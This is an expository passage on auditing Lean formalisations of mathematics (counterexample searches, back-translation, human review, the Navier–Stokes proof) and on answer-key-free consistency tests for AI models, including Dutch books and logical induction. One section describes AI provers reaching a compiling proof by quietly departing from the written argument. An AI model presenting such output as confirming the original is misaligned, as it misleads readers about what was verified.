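A program can look for values that satisfy the hypotheses and make the conclusion false. The auditors' program tries small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10. In the LEAN-GAP project, Aristotle used a counterexample to show that one exercise was false in Lean. The exercise includes the expression n − 2, which Lean computes as 0 when n is 1. The textbook had also allowed n to be 1, so the translation had preserved a mistake in the original.

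Mei and Douglas do something similar for formulas with real and complex numbers. Their program converts a Lean statement into a numerical calculation, picks points from its domain, and compares the two sides. It caught a false claim in a public set of 400 graduate-level statements. The claim implies that some constant C satisfies z ≤ C·z² for every z between 0 and 1. Dividing by z² gives C ≥ 1/z, and 1/z grows without limit as z approaches 0, so no constant is large enough. The Lean translation was accurate, and none of the language models that compared it with the original reported a problem. In the same set, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that had been labeled correct. Experts reviewed them and found real defects in all 41, mostly in the original mathematics.

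Counterexample searches can't detect vacuous theorems. A counterexample has to satisfy the hypotheses, and nothing satisfies contradictory ones, so even an exhaustive search would find none. A true theorem that is weaker than the intended one, such as the formal version of Erdős problem 124, has no counterexamples either. Numerical checks also can't handle most statements about limits or infinite sums, and they may miss a formula that fails only at a few isolated points.

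### Translating back into ordinary language

In back-translation, one language model translates the Lean statement into English, and a second model compares the translation with the original. The comments are removed from the Lean statement first because they often contain the original wording, which the first model could copy instead of reading the code.

Back-translation works well when a condition is plainly missing. It failed for the Fresnel zeros, though the difference between ordering by absolute value and ordering by real part should be visible in English. Ospanov and colleagues found that an automated judge using back-translation approved about 97% of one system's translations of the miniF2F problems, while human reviewers who knew Lean approved about 66%.

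Combining methods makes the accepted statements more reliable, but it also flags more correct ones. In a test on 471 statements from their own project, Mei and Douglas accepted a statement only if it passed the language-model comparisons, the numerical check and the vacuity check. Of the accepted statements, 4.8% were wrong, compared with 15.7% when GPT-5.5 judged alone. But the combined method flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5 alone, so a team that uses it has to spend a good deal of time on false alarms.

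### Having people read the statement

Researchers still use human review as the standard for judging the other methods. For LEAN-GAP, one mathematician rewrites each exercise as a self-contained theorem and prepares the Lean version, and a second mathematician compares the two. By mid-2026, 430 of the 1,966 problems were finished, and Lee and colleagues describe the review as the slowest and most delicate part of the work.

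People also make mistakes. A hand-written version of one LEAN-GAP exercise had the elements of a product in the wrong order, and Claude Opus 4.7 noticed. In their audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues mistakenly state that a theorem about vector spaces needs the space to be finite-dimensional. The theorem is their main example of a missing hypothesis because its Lean version leaves out that condition, but it holds without the condition, at least in Lean. The theorem is that some subspace meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and has the same image as the whole space. If we extend a basis of the null space to a basis of the whole space, the added vectors span such a subspace. The axiom of choice, which Lean includes, allows this in infinite dimensions too. So the Lean version differs from the exercise, but it is true and slightly more general.

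Review also gets harder as projects grow. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checking. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) quote several Lean users who examined the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked through a book that Meta counted as 56% formalised and could not find a single statement without a fatal error.

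### When the formal proof is not the written proof

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm, even when it has the right statement.

Bastounis and colleagues wrote an incorrect proof of a true statement, that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the result compiled. Anyone who took the Lean file as a check of the written proof would have accepted an incorrect proof.

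The paper is mainly about OpenAI's proof, published in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up" in finite time. OpenAI released a long paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and described two places where they differ.

The first is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns a function F on a two-dimensional surface and the function obtained by undoing a derivative of F in a fixed direction. To control m derivatives of the result, the written paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, and the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both break F into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions:

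1. Undoing the derivative can magnify a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k.
2. With m + 4 derivatives of F under control, the contribution of each wave is at most about 1/k³. In two dimensions such a sum is finite whenever the power is greater than 2.
3. The Lean proof uses a ready-made result that needs a sum with 1/k⁴, and pays for it with one more derivative.

The Lean theorem is therefore weaker and doesn't establish the paper's estimate. That estimate still looks right, since 3 is greater than 2, so the mismatch is probably harmless.

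The second difference is larger. Equation 10.19 in the paper bounds a quantity involving the fluid's pressure, to help show that a certain solution is unique. The Lean proof shows uniqueness using a different bound, which depends on an additional quantity. It also replaces the paper's cited theorem about a family of operators called Riesz transforms with a simpler property of those operators.

Neither difference casts doubt on the result, because Lean has checked a complete proof that blow-up occurs. Bastounis and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming any error in the written paper. They argue that the Lean proof doesn't show whether the written argument is correct, because it proves the same theorem by a partly different route. Readers who want to rely on the written argument need referees to check it, as with any other paper.

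Such differences are expected given how AI systems write formal proofs. A system starts from the written argument, tries a version in Lean, reads the errors and revises until the kernel accepts the proof. This process doesn't reward staying close to the original, and if the original has a mistake, the system can only succeed by departing from it. Translating the finished Lean proof back into English doesn't by itself show whether it follows the original argument, because someone still has to check the translation and compare its reasoning with the original.

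A mismatch can also be deliberate. Daura Serrano and colleagues chose whichever route was easiest to formalise, and they say that the Lean version sometimes proves weaker or different steps. For example, it does not prove their bound on the symmetries of a smallest counterexample for every dimension, because it doesn't need the full result.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the difficulty has a more fundamental cause than careless programming. A textbook might give a polynomial equation containing a parameter n, define N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, set r = 1/(N + 1), and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

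The remark is school algebra if N exists. But the equation x + y = n always has a solution, x = n and y = 0, so for this equation there is no such N and r is undefined. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark, but a careless one can get it to compile by using a Lean function that returns the smallest member of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. This makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1.

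To get this right every time, a program would have to determine whether N exists for any equation an author might write. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can do this once the equation has enough unknowns. Their proof uses the mathematics behind Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of finding a general method to decide whether such equations have solutions. Even a program with access to a device that solved the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, would fail. They extend the argument to increasingly complex definitions and conclude that faithful translation in general is beyond every level of a standard ranking of unsolvable problems.

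The mathematics rules out a program that translates every possible text correctly, but it is little guide to how well a translator could do in practice. No program can decide the truth of every statement in arithmetic, yet AI systems prove many theorems. A translator can also stop and ask. An author who writes "the smallest n such that…" should give the reader a reason to think one exists, and Lean has another function for the smallest number, which won't compile without a proof that there is one. A translator that always used this function would make the hidden assumption visible as a missing proof.

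The result doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches either. They arose because nobody had made agreement with the paper a condition of success. They weren't especially hard to find. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra to each of the two passages and asked about discrepancies, it described them in a little over three minutes. Finding every discrepancy in a long paper without such hints would be much harder, but the difficulty would be the ordinary one of needing more time and attention.

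How much the mismatches matter depends on what people want from the proof. Someone who wants to know whether the equations can blow up needs one statement to be translated faithfully, and a few experts can check that by reading it closely. Someone writing another paper that uses the four-derivative estimate from Lemma 8.6 needs that estimate to be true as written, but the kernel has checked only the version with five derivatives.

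## Consistency tests that need no answer key

A kernel can check an answer only when somebody has written a formal statement and a proof. For most questions people ask AI systems, neither exists, and often nobody knows the right answer. An examiner can still compare a system's answers with one another. If a system says that 4657 is prime and also that 43 divides it, at least one of those answers is wrong, and we can tell this without doing the division. We also don't have to ask what the system would have believed if 4657 had been composite, the question that makes sensitivity useless for arithmetic.

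### Relations between questions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give such tests a general form. A consistency rule has two parts:

- P is a relation between questions, and a person can verify that it holds.
- Q is a relation that must hold between the true answers whenever P holds between the questions.

The examiner finds questions related by P, puts them to the system separately, and checks whether its answers are related by Q. The true answers to such questions are always related by Q, so if the system's answers aren't, at least one of them is false, though the test doesn't show which. In the example, P holds between "Is this number prime?" and "Does 43 divide this number?" for any number above 43, and Q holds unless both answers are yes.

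Many systems answer with a credence, the probability they give to a statement, so the table states the rules for credences.

| Relation | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "4657 is prime"; "4657 has exactly two divisors" | The credences are equal |
| Negation | "4657 is prime"; "4657 is not prime" | They add up to 1 |
| Implication | "Argentina will win the World Cup"; "Argentina will get past the group stage" | The second is at least as high as the first |
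| Conjunction | "It will rain"; "It will be windy"; "It will rain and be windy" | The third is no higher than either of the others, and no lower than their sum minus 1 |
| Transitivity | "Ann is taller than Bob"; "Bob is taller than Cal"; "Ann is taller than Cal" | Certainty about the first two requires certainty about the third |
| Conditional probability | "It will rain"; "It will be windy if it rains"; "It will rain and be windy" | The first times the second equals the third |

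### Chess engines, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues began with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. The rules of chess determine the result of a position under perfect play as necessarily as axioms determine a theorem, but nobody can work out that result to check Leela's rating. But people can easily see that certain pairs of positions must have the same result. Rotating the board doesn't change the result if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Swapping White's and Black's positions doesn't change it either, nor does playing the only legal move.

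Leela was consistent most of the time. On 400,000 positions from a game database, exchanging the two sides changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases, and playing a forced move did so in 6.3%. On 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

Some of the rare failures were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% before the move it recommended and at 0% after, because the move let White force mate. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search targeting inconsistent ratings found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies as random sampling did, so a random sample with no violations is weak evidence that there are none.

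Fluri and colleagues also put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as the record time for the men's 100 metres | 42.0% | 16.0% |
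| Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A | 68.6% | 58.8% |

They then told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A model can evidently get better at one check without becoming more consistent in general.

The third set of experiments was about legal decisions, where people often disagree about the right answer. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again for the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases it refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one, so at least one of the two decisions must be wrong, even if we can't tell which. All these language models are long out of date, but most later tests use the same method.

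### What a contradiction costs

Credences can conflict by a little or a lot, unlike yes-or-no answers, which either contradict each other or don't. The size of the conflict can be measured by how much a system would be certain to lose if it bet on its credences. Suppose it has a credence of 0.7 in a statement p and 0.5 in its negation, and each credence is the price at which it will buy or sell a bet that pays 1.00 if the statement is true. It will pay 0.70 for the bet on p and 0.50 for the bet on not-p, 1.20 in all. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the system gets back 1.00 and loses 0.20. With credences of 0.4 and 0.5, it would lose 0.10 by selling both bets, because it would collect 0.90 and pay out 1.00.

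A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that credences are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using this theorem to test language models, since an examiner can work out the sure loss from the credences alone. Andrews suggests keeping a model in one role throughout a test, such as that of a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that its credences should agree across roles.

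Losing bets are easy to find with two statements but hard to find with fourteen. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. They asked 15 models, in a separate conversation for each question, how likely a stock's next-day return was to land in various ranges. In one case a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. A trader can buy the first two bets for 0.7833 and sell the third for 0.8167. The payouts always cancel, so the trader keeps 0.0334. Spread over three bets, this is about 0.011 per unit staked. On the same scale, credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p give a profit of 0.10.

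The average score ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Further experiments showed that GPT-OSS-120B's good score was fragile. Its incoherence rose when the prompt mentioned that the person asking had had coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%, and some irrelevant remarks increased it about tenfold. Randomness was not the main cause, because 95% of the model's answers were the same in all five repetitions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked all fourteen questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared, so the model could make its answers agree when it saw the questions together. It didn't reliably do so when they came one at a time, as they would from different users.

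### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

An AI system's credences in a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 miss that total by 0.10, and so do credences of 0.89 and 0.01. But the second pair is arguably worse, because it puts the chance that the statement is false at 11% by one answer and 1% by the other, an elevenfold difference that would matter to anyone insuring against it.

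Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a measure that takes this into account. They imagine a market whose opening prices are the forecaster's credences. A trader can move any price, and earns more for moving it further in the right direction. If the trader moves a price from f to g, the profit is log(g/f) if the statement turns out true and log((1 − g)/(1 − f)) if it turns out false. The score is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. For a credence of a in a statement and b in its negation, we can find it like this:

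1. The trader moves the prices to g for the statement and 1 − g for its negation, so that they add up to 1.
2. If the statement is true, the total profit is 2 log g − log(a(1 − b)). If it is false, the profit is 2 log(1 − g) − log((1 − a)b).
3. Raising g increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal.
4. That profit is −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

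Credences of 0.7 in a statement and 0.5 in its negation score 0.043, and the trader's new prices are about 0.60 and 0.40. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057. Paleka and colleagues chose 0.010 as the threshold for failing a check.

They then tested whether inconsistent forecasters were also inaccurate, using questions whose outcomes became known in mid-2024 and forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a credence and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Across all ten of their checks, inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. Errors on MMLU, a general exam for language models, correlated with the same scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore predicted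 forecasting accuracy only slightly better than a general exam did.

The individual checks differed greatly. The conditional probability rule had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions, but the negation rule had 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by replacing its credences with the trader's corrected prices. This made it more consistent on the rule they used for the correction, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. Consistency and accuracy probably correlate across models largely because better models are better at both.

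Andrews and Sarkar found a much higher rank correlation, 0.91, between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models. But the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models may have learned the stock returns in training.

### Negation and chance in the tests of 2026

Some models still make mistakes with negation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewordings that should either keep the answer or reverse it. In one family, the base question is whether cats are mammals, and one rewording is whether it is not the case that it is not true that they are. A model passes a family only if it answers all five questions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the families. If the rewordings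 had been as easy as the base questions and its errors unrelated, it would have passed about 95%.

The larger GPT-5.4 passed 50% of the families with nested negations when it answered immediately and 94% when it reasoned first. But reasoning reduced its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, because it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, which was always wrong according to the answer key. That answer can be correct in some cases. In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" does not imply that some unicorns are white, since there may be none. The score therefore depends on which answer the key lists as correct in such cases. Gu and Chen say their test measures consistency, but it needs an answer key, and a model that gave five wrong answers that agreed with each other would fail it.

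In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared two models without using an answer key. One was Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and the other was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. They asked ten related questions about each of 160 short texts, where exactly one of three possible labels applies to each text. For example, they asked whether the label was "contradiction", whether it was not, and whether it was one of the other two.

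The sum of Jev's credences in a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what variation between repeated calls would produce. For Qwen, the average difference was 0.293 when Li and colleagues calculated its credence from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word, and 0.122 when they asked it to write down a probability. With the next-word method, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The questions were the same under both methods, so how the examiner obtains a credence can matter as much as which model they test.

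Some rules are also easy to obey by accident. If a rule requires only that at least one of two statements be true, three of the four combinations of answers obey it, so a system that guesses at random passes 75% of the time. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, write each rule as a logical formula and correct for this:

score = (rate of obeying the rule − rate expected by chance) / (1 − rate expected by chance).

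A model that obeys this rule 80% of the time scores only 0.2. Richardson and colleagues applied the formula to the next-word predictions of models that had learned from text but hadn't been further trained as assistants. Such a model should treat "airplane" as a good continuation of "A computer is not an" and a bad one of "A computer is an". The models did poorly overall, and larger models consistently did worse than smaller ones on some rules.

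A model that favors one answer can also pass part of a test by accident. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". One question is whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They scored each model by the lower of two figures, its accuracy on questions where "yes" was right and its accuracy on those where "no" was right, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only 9 models beat chance. For some models, asking whether a conclusion was "not correct" instead of "incorrect" changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

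### Steady answers and newer models

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested whether a model's answers change when an irrelevant sentence precedes the question. For instance, they put a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 to its altered versions, and measured how much the answers shifted.

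On simple arithmetic problems, a right answer was more stable than a wrong one 91.7% of the time, on average across 16 models. Agreement among repeated answers to the unaltered question favored the right answer 86.1% of the time. On school statistics questions, the figures were 59.7% and 57.7%, compared with 50% by chance. Stability is a good sign of correctness in some subjects and almost useless in others, and the examiner can't tell which without an answer key for at least some of the questions.

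The newest models do well on harder relations than negation. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability. Suppose a model has read a news source's record and thinks there is a 60% chance that the source is careful. It gives the source's latest report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. Its overall credence in the report should then be

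0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed from the calculated one by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had a gap equivalent to about 9 points for credences near 50%. When the prompt stated every probability and the models only had to calculate the answer, all seven were nearly perfect on the simpler problems.

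Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from settled disagreements. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove most of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps varied as much, but around values other than zero, so averaging would not help. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. This is partly inevitable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

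In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), hardly any sets of credences were exactly coherent, but the departures were often small. To make a typical model's credences coherent, each would have to change by about 1.5 percentage points for questions about where cities are, 5.2 for the uses of medicines and 6.2 for the meanings of words.

### Why doubt about a theorem counts as incoherent

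The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in everything that is true in all possible worlds. A system with a credence of 0.60 in "4657 is prime" will sell, for 0.60, a bet that pays 1.00 if 4657 is prime. Since 4657 is prime in every possible world, the system always loses 0.40, and this single bet is already a Dutch book. The loss is twice that from credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p, although the 0.60 may only reflect that the system hasn't done the division.

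The only coherent credence in an unproved conjecture of arithmetic is 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. Any mathematician who thought in 2025 that the Riemann hypothesis was probably but not certainly true was incoherent by this standard. The standard again requires logical omniscience, here stated in terms of credences instead of knowledge.

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, notes that we never observe people's credences directly. We hear them say that they don't know the twelfth digit of π, or see them complain about their change after counting it wrongly, and we use "credence" in a theory meant to explain such behaviour. A defender of the standard probability laws could look for another explanation and maintain that the person's credence in the mathematical truth is 1. This defence is less useful for language models, because the examiner asks the model for a number and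 bets against that number.

In practice, examiners avoid the problem by choosing which outcomes count as possible. If the test contains only "4657 is prime" and its negation, and either may be true, then credences of 0.60 and 0.40 are coherent. Suppose the examiner then adds nineteen statements of the form "2 divides 4657", one for each prime up to 67, and the rule that either 4657 is prime or at least one of these primes divides it. A system that gives 0 to all nineteen and 0.60 to "4657 is prime" will sell bets on all twenty statements for a total of 0.60. At least one bet must pay 1.00, so the system loses at least 0.40. The examiner can discover this without knowing whether 4657 is prime.

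But a system that gives 0.40 to "43 divides 4657" and 0 to the other eighteen passes the test. To catch it, the examiner has to add more arithmetic, such as 43 × 108 = 4644 and 4657 = 4644 + 13. Each addition either increases the sure loss or leaves it unchanged, as Andrews and Sarkar note about their measure. Once the examiner has added enough arithmetic to settle the question, only the right answer avoids a loss, and the test has become an answer key. This doesn't happen with contingent matters such as tomorrow's stock prices, because logic alone can't settle them.

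### Hacking's weaker standard

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a set of bets shows someone is irrational only if that person would lose in every world they have not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. These personal possibilities may include worlds that could not have existed, much like the scenarios in Collin's account of luck.

Before doing any division, a person has not ruled out a world where 4657 is composite. In that world they keep the 0.60 and pay nothing, so selling the bet is not a sure loss and a credence of 0.60 is permissible. Trying all nineteen divisors rules that world out, and the same credence becomes irrational. This matches ordinary judgement, since we don't criticise people for being unsure of a sum they haven't done.

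The standard may be too weak, though. Someone who never reasons rules nothing out by reasoning, so even credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p might be acceptable in a person who has not noticed that the two can't both be true. The standard is also hard to apply to a language model, because the examiner would have to know which possibilities the model has ruled out, and the model's credences are the main evidence about that.

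Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, raise a different difficulty. Proposals of this kind relax the laws of probability until a person has proved how two statements are related, but they don't explain what credence is reasonable before then. Someone who has no idea what the 87,653rd digit of π is should presumably give about a 10% chance that it is a 7, but Hacking's standard would allow 99%.

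### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wanted a standard for credences in unproved statements. They also used bets, but they limited the people placing them. The set-up works as follows:

1. A slow, reliable process proves theorems and publishes more of them each day.
2. Each day the reasoner announces a credence for statements in a formal language, which serves as the price of a share that is worth 1.00 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
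3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a program that runs in polynomial time, so it can't simply work out every hard theorem in advance.
4. To value a trader's shares, we consider every way of calling statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far.
5. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.

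A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can be one.

A credence of 0.60 in "4657 is prime" does not break the rule, because a trader who buys that share gains 0.40 only once. A pattern of mistakes does break it. Suppose a reasoner assigns a credence of 0.60 to each odd number it meets being prime. A trader can sell it a share for each of the 50 odd numbers between 4600 and 4700, collect 30.00, and pay out only 12.00, because 12 of the numbers are prime. The trader can repeat this with larger numbers forever, and can limit its risk by waiting for earlier bets to be settled before making new ones.

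A reasoner that knows only that these numbers are odd should therefore settle on a credence of about 12/50, or 0.24. If it also knows which of them the school rule accepts, it should give those about 12/28, or 0.43. Traders can use fast methods for recognising primes, so a logical inductor must eventually do about as well as those methods.

Logical inductors also learn how statements are related before they can settle the statements themselves. For example, a program given the input 7 can't return both 0 and 1. A logical inductor learns to give such pairs of claims credences that add up to no more than about 1, even if the program would take too long to run. In the limit, its credences obey all the laws of probability, including the requirement that theorems have probability 1.

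*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why step 4 does not wait for proofs. If shares paid out only when somebody proved the statement, the price would measure whether the statement is provable. When nobody can prove or refute a statement, shares in it and in its negation would both be worth nothing. Under step 4, a share in the statement and a share in its negation are together worth exactly 1.00 on every permitted assignment, so the two prices should add up to about 1 even though neither share ever pays out.

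Garrabrant and colleagues call their own program impractical. It uses computing time inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions are worth working on. Its good properties hold only in the limit or after a time for which only poor bounds are known.

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its credences on any finite number of days, because traders can gain only a limited amount from those days. So a system could answer every question in an exam absurdly and still satisfy the logical induction criterion. No finite record of answers can show that a system violates the criterion, so testing for it would be a trivial verification however many questions the examiner asked.

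## How a system can be consistent without knowing

A system's answers may agree with one another because they are all true or because one simple rule produced them all. Someone who says yes to everything will give the same answer to any two wordings of a question.

### Answering by a fixed rule

Each strategy in this table passes some consistency tests, but none of them amounts to knowledge.

| Strategy | Tests it passes | A relation that catches it |
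|---|---|---|
| Say yes to everything | Paraphrase, implication, conjunction | Negation |
| Give everything a credence of 0.5 | Paraphrase, negation | Three possibilities, exactly one of which is true |
| Reverse every truth value | Paraphrase, negation | Conjunction |
| Reverse the simple statements and work out the compound ones from them | Every rule about "and", "or" and "not" | Facts about the subject |

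A system that says yes to everything will say both that 4657 is prime and that it isn't. One that gives everything a credence of 0.5 is consistent on these two claims, because its credences add up to 1. But if we ask it separately whether 4657 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, its three credences add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

A system that reverses every truth value labels "4657 is prime" false and "4659 is prime" true. Only 4657 is prime, so the system also labels "both are prime" true, which contradicts its first answer. Checking the conjunction reveals the reversal only if one of the two statements is true and the other false. If both are true, the system labels each statement and their conjunction false, which is consistent.

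The fourth system avoids this mistake because it works out "both are prime" from its own answers about 4657 and 4659. No test that uses only "and", "or" and "not" can catch it, so the examiner needs some arithmetic. Exactly one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3. Of 4656, 4657 and 4658, only 4656 is a multiple of 3, but the system says that 4657 and 4658 both are.

### Contradictions that no pair reveals

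Suppose a system gives these three answers:

- Ann or Bob is at home.
- Ann is not at home, or Bob is.
- Bob is not at home.

Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three can't, so an examiner who compares them two at a time will find nothing wrong. The first two are both true if Bob is at home, the first and third if only Ann is, and the second and third if nobody is. But the third requires Bob to be out, and in that case the first requires Ann to be at home and the second requires her to be out.

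Testing larger groups of claims together doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 26 people sit in a circle and, for each person, a system outputs the claim that they are taller than the next. Any 25 of these claims could be true together, so only a test that includes all 26 will find the contradiction.

You can show that a set of answers is consistent by finding one way for all of them to be true. This can take a very long time, because 100 simple statements, each either true or false, have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a fast method for this problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. A fast method does exist if each answer joins at most two simple statements with "or", as in the example about Ann and Bob, but allowing three makes the general problem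 hard. Even so, programs called SAT solvers handle many very large cases that come up in practice.

No method can check every set of axioms about all numbers for consistency. A statement follows from some axioms exactly when the axioms together with its negation are inconsistent. A program that could always determine whether axioms are consistent could therefore always determine whether a statement follows from them, which Church and Turing proved impossible. A program can search for a contradiction and will eventually find one if it exists, but if there is none, the search may never end.

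*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists "Does this axiom set entail a contradiction?" among the questions that no language model can always answer correctly. It also proves that a model that always answers yes or no when asked whether a given program ever stops must be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong only finitely often, we could add a table of corrections and get a program that was always right, which is impossible. The same argument works for consistency. A model can avoid such errors by declining to answer, but then it hasn't checked the axioms.

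### A false theory without a contradiction

Even an examiner with unlimited time could not catch every false theory by looking for contradictions. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, a list of axioms about the natural numbers, addition and multiplication. Kurt Gödel showed how to represent proofs as numbers, which turns "Peano arithmetic is consistent" into the arithmetical statement that no number represents a proof of 0 = 1. The example assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe.

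1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove the statement that it is consistent.
2. If adding the opposite statement to the axioms led to a contradiction, that would be a proof by contradiction that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
3. By step 1 there is no such proof, so adding the opposite statement leads to no contradiction.

The result is a consistent theory that includes the false claim that some number represents a proof of 0 = 1. A system that believed this theory could get every sum right, since the theory includes all the ordinary axioms. If an examiner asked whether 0 represents such a proof, the system would correctly say no, and it would say the same about 1, 2 and every other number. None of these answers contradicts the claim that such a number exists, so the examiner could keep asking forever without finding a contradiction.

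If the examiner asked the system to produce the number, it would fail. This failure wouldn't be a contradiction either, because people often have good reason to believe something exists without being able to produce it. Mathematicians reject the theory because they have reasons to think Peano arithmetic is consistent. The main reason is that its axioms seem to be true of the natural numbers, and true statements can't contradict one another.

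Primality is different because a finite calculation settles it. A consistent system that accepts enough arithmetic must therefore correctly answer whether 4657 is prime.

### The isolation objection

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about ordinary beliefs. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, not by resting on beliefs that need no support. The isolation objection is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still have nothing to do with the world. For example, the absence of contradictions in a detective novel is no reason to believe that the murder took place.

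Coherentists reply that coherent beliefs must be consistent and must also support and explain one another. This reply helps with the false theory of arithmetic, because people who accepted that theory would be relying on the axioms of Peano arithmetic while believing that those axioms contradict one another, which gives them a reason to doubt the theory. It helps less with the novel, where the clues support the detective's conclusion very well.

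In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour added a requirement that the system include beliefs that arise spontaneously, as perceptual beliefs do, and the belief that many of them are reliable. New observations then keep testing the system, and someone who believed the novel would soon observe things that conflict with it. BonJour did not extend this account to logic and mathematics. He thought that people need some knowledge of logic before they can judge whether beliefs cohere, and that this knowledge therefore can't come from coherence.

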